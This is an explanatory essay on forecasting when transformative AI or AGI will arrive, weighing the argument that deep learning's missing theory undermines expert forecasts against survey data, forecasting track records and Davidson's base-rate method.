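# AI timelines under fifty years and the missing theory of deep learning

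## What is being forecast, and why might missing theory matter?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or impact on the world. Many forecasters expect that within about fifty years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most recent progress in AI comes from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and nobody can fully explain mathematically why it works as well as it does. Some critics think this gap means that the experts behind the forecasts know less about the future of AI than their standing suggests.

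### The milestones and why their dates differ

The foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, brought the term "transformative AI" into its public writing in 2016. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the term two definitions. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

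- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It can drive the transition itself, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale it meant, the foundation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

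Karnofsky defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), following Wikipedia at the time, as a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. Other writers use looser definitions, in which the machine has to match people on nearly all such tasks. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) compares machines with workers, and its definition has changed. Karnofsky used the term for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, use a much stricter definition, in which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

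Transformative AI could arrive before either of the other two. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that AGI, HLMI and "human-level AI" all focus attention on systems that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky's term, transformative AI, requires neither. AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while remaining poor at most other human work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggested that a definition based on impact might be too vague to work with, because it does not specify what the program looks like or does. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought the vagueness helped to communicate what her colleagues cared about. She said they had more specific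 systems in mind for concrete planning, such as one deep learning model or a cluster of similar ones.

The ability could also come first and the transformation years later. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires. He put the lag between superintelligence and competence in senior jobs at six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Open Philanthropy similarly distinguished between when developments make an impact inevitable and when the world feels it. For example, the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world by 1810, although most of its effects came later.

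Two people can forecast different years solely because they define their terms differently. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing AI already qualifies as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is now debatable. Anyone persuaded by the article would think AGI has already arrived but would still have to forecast when transformative AI will.

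### A timeline is a distribution

Forecasters often give a single year, usually the median, by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The full forecast is a probability distribution over all possible dates, including "never". The chance of a timeline under fifty years is the share of that probability that falls within fifty years of the forecast, which means before about 2076 for a forecast made in 2026 and before about 2071 for one made in 2021.

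Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord, the most likely year in it is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. These figures imply that Ord gives his milestone a 50 to 90 percent chance of arriving before 2076, and that Kokotajlo gives his a chance above 90 percent, or close to it.

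A person can also take short timelines seriously without thinking they are likely. In 2016 Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. An objection strong enough to refute a 90 percent forecast might not refute a claim this modest.

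### Deep learning in brief

A deep network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The formula contains adjustable numbers, the parameters, and the largest models have many billions of them. Training begins with random values. The computer runs the network on examples from the training data and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a little in that direction. This is gradient descent, and one step of it is

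θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats the step a great many times, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a guide that Karnofsky wrote for his blog, contrasts training with ordinary programming. Nobody has to write instructions for recognising a dog, but learning from examples takes a lot of processing power, and by 2021 training a single model could cost millions of dollars.

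A low loss on the training data proves little by itself, since a network might have memorised its examples. Researchers therefore check the network on separate data, called test data. Good performance on data outside the training set is called generalisation. Classical statistics suggests that a formula with too many adjustable numbers will overfit, meaning that it will fit the accidents of its examples and then fail on new ones. Deep networks often have far more parameters than this reasoning would allow, yet they generalise well. A theory of deep learning would have to explain why. More ambitiously, it would predict what a network will learn, and how well, from its architecture, data and training rule.

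### The objection from missing theory

On 12 September 2021, a contributor using the name Venky1024 posted *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Venky1024, who had studied and used deep learning models, doubted that AGI would arrive within about fifty years. The post mentions other grounds for doubt, including the limits of existing systems and how little anyone understands about human consciousness and the brain, but its main argument concerns the theoretical understanding of deep learning. The argument runs as follows, in numbered steps.

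1. The case for short timelines leans heavily on the predictions of experts in the field.
2. These experts build largely by trial and error, and have no first-principles explanation of why their models succeed.
3. Without such an explanation, an expert who predicts a qualitatively better kind of AI has little to go on except the rapid progress that anyone can see.
4. So expert forecasts may be little better than a layperson's.
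5. So one should be more sceptical of short timelines.

The first three are premises and the last two are conclusions. The post only implies premise 3, but the argument needs it to get from how experts build AI to how well they forecast it.

Premise 1 does not closely match the conclusion. Venky1024 says most experts believe AGI will arrive by 2100 at the latest, but a researcher could believe that and still expect it after 2071. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, does cite a 2023 survey with an earlier median date for HLMI, 2047. Forecasters can also draw on expert opinion without surveys. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that surveys gave him relatively little to go on, and put more weight on long technical conversations with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He was still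 relying on experts, though more carefully. Five days before the forum post appeared, Karnofsky (2021), in *AI timelines*, drew on several lines of argument and asked why experts had reached no robust consensus. If historical base rates, comparisons with the brain or measured trends can support a short timeline by themselves, premise 1 is too strong.

On premise 2, Venky1024 acknowledges that researchers at Google or DeepMind have ideas and rules of thumb for choosing a loss function or network architecture. But they find much of the design by trying one wiring or parameter setting after another, rather than deriving it from theory. The post contrasts this with physics, which has a precise mathematical framework for electrons and quarks and a model of the cosmos. In Venky1024's view, deep learning had nothing remotely comparable. Some researchers would like to develop such a theory. Imbue's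 *Learning Mechanics*, a 2026 interview, describes the hope for a "physics of deep learning", a highly mathematical account of the training process and of the choice of settings that govern it. Premise 2 depends on how far theorists have already come.

Premise 3 is the one I would expect to carry most of the dispute, were it not that the post never argues for it.

People often predict regularities that they cannot explain, and a forecaster's rule of thumb can yield good predictions, just as a physicist's theory can. Whether this is true of AI depends on whether anyone can predict the abilities of larger models without a full theory. Step 4 can be checked more directly, by looking at how accurate the experts' earlier forecasts were.

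### Less certain, or later?

"More sceptical" in step 5 can mean two things. The gap in theory might make the date less certain, so a forecaster should spread probability over a wider range of years. Or it might make the date later, so the whole forecast should shift to later years.

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2026 has a median of 2050 and puts 90 percent of the probability before 2076. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which gives the long tail of late dates that most published timelines have. In the second row of the table, the forecaster doubles only the spread of that curve, and in the third, only the median wait, from 24 years to 48.

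| Forecast | Median | Before 2031 | Before 2076 | After 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2050 | 0.3% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Less certain | 2050 | 8% | 74% | 11% |
| Later | 2074 | under 0.01% | 53% | 10% |

Both changes lower the probability of arrival within fifty years, so they are easy to confuse. But greater uncertainty makes arrival in the next five years much more likely, while a later date all but rules it out. Greater uncertainty does not always lower the fifty-year probability, however. If the median stays fixed, a wider spread pulls the probability of arrival before any given date towards 50 percent, so someone who began with 10 percent before 2076 would end up with more.

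The post does not make clear which of the two its author, Venky1024, meant. When other forum users asked for a number, Venky1024 was reluctant to give one, and explained that the doubt came less from a rival forecast than from finding the arguments for short timelines unconvincing. Venky1024 did put the probability of AGI within fifty years below 50 percent, because it had not happened yet and current directions seemed unlikely to lead there, but called this "a very weak justification". On a scale from 0 in the 1950s to 100 for AGI, Venky1024 could not say whether the field had reached 5, 0.5 or 0.05. That answer expresses wide uncertainty, but a probability below 50 percent places the median after 2071, which is a tentative claim that AGI will arrive late.

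The choice of timeline matters for planning. Ord compares a government that picks whichever credible timeline suits it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Carrying on would be easier to justify if the mayor had good evidence that the eruption was a century away.

A critic who argues that AGI will arrive later because deep learning lacks a theory has to explain why ignorance would delay AGI as well as make its arrival harder to predict. One possible reason is that deep learning has limits its builders cannot see, and that AGI will need some other method. Another is that engineers cannot get far with a technology until somebody understands why it works, a claim that can be tested against the history of earlier technologies.

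## When do experts expect it, and how good is their record?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when machines will outdo human workers. In the latest answers, from December 2024, researchers collectively gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, and only the first is within the next fifty years, although the two questions describe almost the same event.

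### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published in leading machine learning venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six conferences and journals since. The questions have stayed nearly the same, so the answers show how opinion has changed. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site that covered the 2024 survey after AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

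| Answers collected | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, but not steadily. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the date from the 2022 survey as 2060, only one year earlier than the date from 2016. The date from the 2023 survey, which followed the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, was thirteen years earlier still. Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the even-odds dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Respondents do not seem to have derived their new HLMI date from their forecasts for individual tasks.

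A date in the 2040s is not new either. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. However, Müller and Bostrom used the term in Karnofsky's looser sense, which covers most professions rather than every task.

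For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

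A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers with little concern about AI risk had ignored the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 percent. Katja Grace, who leads the project, answered such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She noted that the invitation had described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that surveys with mailing lists this long typically get replies from around 10 percent. She also found that people with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

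### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts builds a probability curve from them. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of lopsided curves over positive numbers, and two parameters determine the shape of each curve. The fitting procedure looks for the parameters that make the following sum as small as possible:

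(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities for arrival within t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, and F(t) is the probability on the fitted curve. Finally, the researchers took the mean of all N fitted curves at each point in time:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year this mean reaches 50 percent. It need not match anyone's opinion. Suppose one expert is sure HLMI will arrive by 2035 and another is sure it will not arrive before 2100. Their mean is 50 percent for the whole period in between, though one puts the probability at 100 percent and the other at zero.

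Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98 percent. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly made little difference to the combined result.

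The method of averaging mattered more. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities is useless because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. For a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Adamczewski used the median probability at each date, which gives a narrower curve than the mean probability, but he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations. The result was a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

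On that reading, the researchers of 2023 gave a timeline under fifty years a 50 percent chance. They also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

The predicted date also depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The raw answers differ in the same direction, with a typical respondent in the first group giving 20 years for a 50 percent chance and a typical respondent in the second giving a 30 percent chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The move towards earlier dates holds with either version, since even 34 years is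 shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. AI Impacts calls the second milestone "full automation of labor", which it defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the survey asks respondents to consider only whether this is feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. The even-odds date for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, each time more than fifty years later than the date for tasks.

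In 2023, among respondents asked about fixed periods, the median chance of HLMI within forty years was 50 percent. The median chance that all occupations would be automatable within fifty years was 10 percent. These estimates are hard to reconcile. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and an occupation consists largely of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

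Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may forecast adoption despite the instructions. The occupation question also comes after respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and name a job they expect to be among the last to go.

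One reason to prefer the later date is that thinking about real jobs might remind people of obstacles they would miss when answering an abstract question. But the 2023 respondents were not obviously good at identifying those obstacles. The job category they most often named as likely to be among the last automated was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, and AI has since advanced very quickly in both programming and mathematics.

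The surveys contain other inconsistencies. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that respondents gave AI only a 10 percent chance of being vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. In his view, machines that beat people at everything would be vastly better from the first day.

Someone who had already worked out a probability distribution would give roughly the same date however the question was asked. Most respondents seem to form an opinion when they read the question. This gives some support to Venky1024's view that experts without a theory have little to go on except the progress that anyone can see. The thirteen-year jump after ChatGPT, which anyone could try, also fits this view. In the FAQ, Grace responds to a similar criticism, that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predictions. She does not claim that they have one, and she calls the forecasts "rough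 estimates". She defends collecting them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than one that nobody has stated openly.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an exceptional record on questions about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

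- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast the arrival of such a system indirectly, by estimating the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

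With the other 20 percent included, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and by 2065 about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. These experts' estimates therefore put even odds of AGI somewhere in the late 2050s, rather than at 2050. For the fifty years to 2076, the figures imply a chance between 60 and 80 percent. This arithmetic is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

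A forecast of what a panel will say also differs from a forecast of the technology, since the panel might not agree that a development has happened until years later. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, a forum user objected that the institute had reported a similar forecast as a plain probability. The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to judge in 2030 that events most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress.

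Another LEAP question is more relevant to transformative AI because it concerns impact. Panellists estimated how likely AI's effect by 2040 was to fall at each level of a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. Experts considered level 8 most likely, but on average they gave 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, a combined 35 percent chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture. Superforecasters put that chance at 31.5 percent.

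Other groups tend to give earlier dates. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. With so few respondents, the poll shows little beyond the fact that some researchers now hold these views.

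### Forecasts from the 1960s to 2021

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Simon and Minsky were leading experts, and their record should make anyone cautious about expert confidence. They misjudged how far the AI programs of their time would go, but not because they lacked insight into their own programs. Most programs then followed rules that a programmer had written out, so the programmer could explain why they worked in a way that nobody can for a large neural network. A theory of a method helps forecast a timeline only if it also shows the method's limits.

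In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of their prediction, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. Critics of expert surveys still cite this kind of finding. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objects that such polls have a poor track record, and the article refers to a 2012 study in which experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than public opinion.

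If that is Armstrong and Sotala's study, the description overstates its findings. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so nobody could measure how close each prediction came. Armstrong and Sotala could compare the predicted dates and count those that had already passed. Two groups that predict similar dates may still differ in accuracy on other questions about AI, but the similarity does suggest that expertise made little difference when people chose a distant date.

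Short-range forecasts allow a better test because their results arrive sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by the end of June 2022, but the best score by then was about 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, though they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberately altered pictures. The forecasters were skilled generalists rather than AI researchers, so their error on MATH is evidence against the reliability of outsiders' forecasts at least as much as those of the field.

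### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

A larger set of forecasts can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions by several groups with eighteen months of progress. Benjamin Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, he scores his own forecasts among the others, and he chose which ones to discuss. The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The 80 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

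| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
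| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

All of these forecasts underestimated progress. Todd predicted faster progress than average on both benchmarks, but his forecasts still fell well short. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. He thinks his forecast of $225bn in combined revenue for the frontier companies may have been too optimistic. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much. What they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

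The largest miss may be in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers forecast when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years. If it holds up, the researchers' median forecast, which looked 30 years ahead, was about 28 years too late. Todd also thought a solution unlikely, giving it a 7 percent chance by December 2027. If the proof contains an error, the survey's forecast could still prove right, but the FrontierMath scores would still stand.

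The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred slightly in the other direction. Todd cites an estimate by its creators, the AI Futures Project, that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the world was about two to five months behind the scenario after eighteen months, in October 2026. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn. Todd also points out that *AI 2027* described the course its creators thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Falling slightly behind the scenario therefore does not show that the median was too early.

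Most forecasters got the wider economy right. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### From benchmarks to fifty years

These results are evidence against the claim that experts forecast no better than laypeople, at least over a year or two. The LEAP answers are further evidence against it. In spring 2026 the public's median date for an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours was 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028. Before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond that, so the public's date will be much too late unless progress slows sharply. Experts are not clearly better than all outsiders, though, because superforecasters did worse than experts on Todd's count but gave earlier dates in LEAP.

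The forecasters' misses are not independent, however, so they are weaker evidence about the next fifty years than the same number of unrelated misses would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the new one and the old. Anyone who hedged this way would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says that his later forecasts were more accurate.

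How much the benchmarks matter also depends on the milestone. HLMI requires machines to beat humans at every task, so it can't arrive until they do so at the hardest ones. Benchmarks mostly measure the tasks that machines learn soonest. In 2023 researchers thought it would be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. If they were right, solving a Millennium problem decades early would not bring HLMI forward. Transformative AI could come from faster science alone, so early success in mathematics is better evidence for short timelines to transformative AI than to HLMI.

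Even there, a forecaster has to assume that success at proofs will carry over to the rest of science. Simon had grounds for a similar hope. About nine years before he predicted machines that could do any human work, he and his colleagues had built a program that proved theorems in logic.

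## What can base rates and brain comparisons say about the date?

Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive without polling AI researchers or having a theory of deep learning. They can treat AGI as an ambitious project that has gone on for seventy years without success, and ask how often such projects succeed. They can also compare the computation used to train AI with the computation brains do, and estimate when companies will be able to afford enough of it.

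### Seventy years without success

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out the base-rate method in detail in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by a certain year. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

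The simplest answer uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every possible chance was equally likely. For AGI, each year of research is a trial. The expected chance of success is 1/2 before the first year, and 1/(n + 2) after n years without AGI.

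Nobody should have started at 1/2. It implies a 50 percent chance that researchers would build AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance that they would do so within ten. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance p for the first year. In the version he preferred, the chance for the next year after n failed years is

1 / (n + 1/p)

which is Laplace's rule again when p is 1/2. The chance of failure in that next year is (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p). For the year after, the top and bottom of the fraction are each larger by one. When the forecaster multiplies these fractions over m years, each bottom cancels the next top, and the chance of m more failures is

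(n + 1/p − 1) / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

Subtracting this from one gives the chance of success within m years:

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

In 2026, n is 70, and m is 50 for a fifty-year timeline. Laplace's p of 1/2 gives 50/121, or about 41 percent. Davidson's central choice, 1/300, gives 50/419, or about 12 percent. Neither figure depends on neural networks, so a gap in the theory of deep learning does not affect them.

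### Choosing the inputs

A first-year chance of 1/N means even odds of success within the first N − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to thinking, in 1956, that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries. Davidson arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement.

| Comparison | Reasoning | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 |
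| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Of ten such projects, fewer than 0.5 should succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures falls each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson found the comparison with scientific fields the most informative, but his eleven examples are all successes. The cautious estimate of 1/300 is meant to correct for that. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for p, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 4 to 23 percent chance of AGI in the fifty years from 2026.

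Moving the start date by a few decades changes the estimate only slightly. At the end of 2020, with p at 1/300, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4.2 percent if the count began in 1956 and 4.8 percent if it began in 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to revise the estimate after a few decades of failure. A very early start lowers the estimate much more. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting from then gives only 0.22 percent. But that count treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the figure rose to 3.1 percent.

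The choice of trial has a larger effect. Besides calendar years, Davidson counted growth in the total amount of research and growth in the computation used to train the largest models. He expected both to grow fast, so the years to 2036 would contain a disproportionate number of trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent for research and 15 percent for computation. He averaged these versions, with some weight on a start in 2000 and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, and got 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5 and 35 percent.

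A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at AGI, still less one with a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. Davidson does not need the trials to be real. He sets that probability, p, by asking how likely success was within, say, fifty or a hundred years of effort, so the answer barely changes if the trials are months instead of years. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years but were within a factor of two of the simple model after a few decades. The commenter is right that p rests on judgement, which no formula can remove.

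Davidson acknowledged a more serious limitation, which is that the method ignores how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. After the past five years of progress, it may well make them too low.

### The burden of proof

Venky1024's post, *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, seems to treat a timeline of more than fifty years as the default until somebody proves otherwise. One commenter asked why, arguing that if the evidence is unconvincing on both sides, people still have to make the best estimate they can.

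If we count calendar years from 1956, Davidson's formula favours a wait of more than fifty years as the default. Even the highest possible p gives at most a 42 percent (50/120) chance of AGI in the next fifty years, so by this measure Venky1024's estimate, which was below 50 percent, is unremarkable. But the chance falls below 5 percent only if p is below about 1/880, which means thinking in 1956 that AGI would probably take almost nine centuries. That is a strong claim about how hard AGI is, and it needs its own argument.

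Many people find the idea of transformative AI this century so wild that they think the arguments for it had better be very good. Karnofsky first reacted this way too, and he tried to make the reaction precise by asking which simple view of the world makes the idea look unlikely, and how unlikely. Davidson's numbers, which Karnofsky gives as about 13 percent by 2060, imply a modest burden of proof. Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50 percent by that year. Moving from 13 to 50 percent requires evidence about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific progress. AGI would include this ability, so his milestone could come sooner than AGI, and the burden would be a little lighter.

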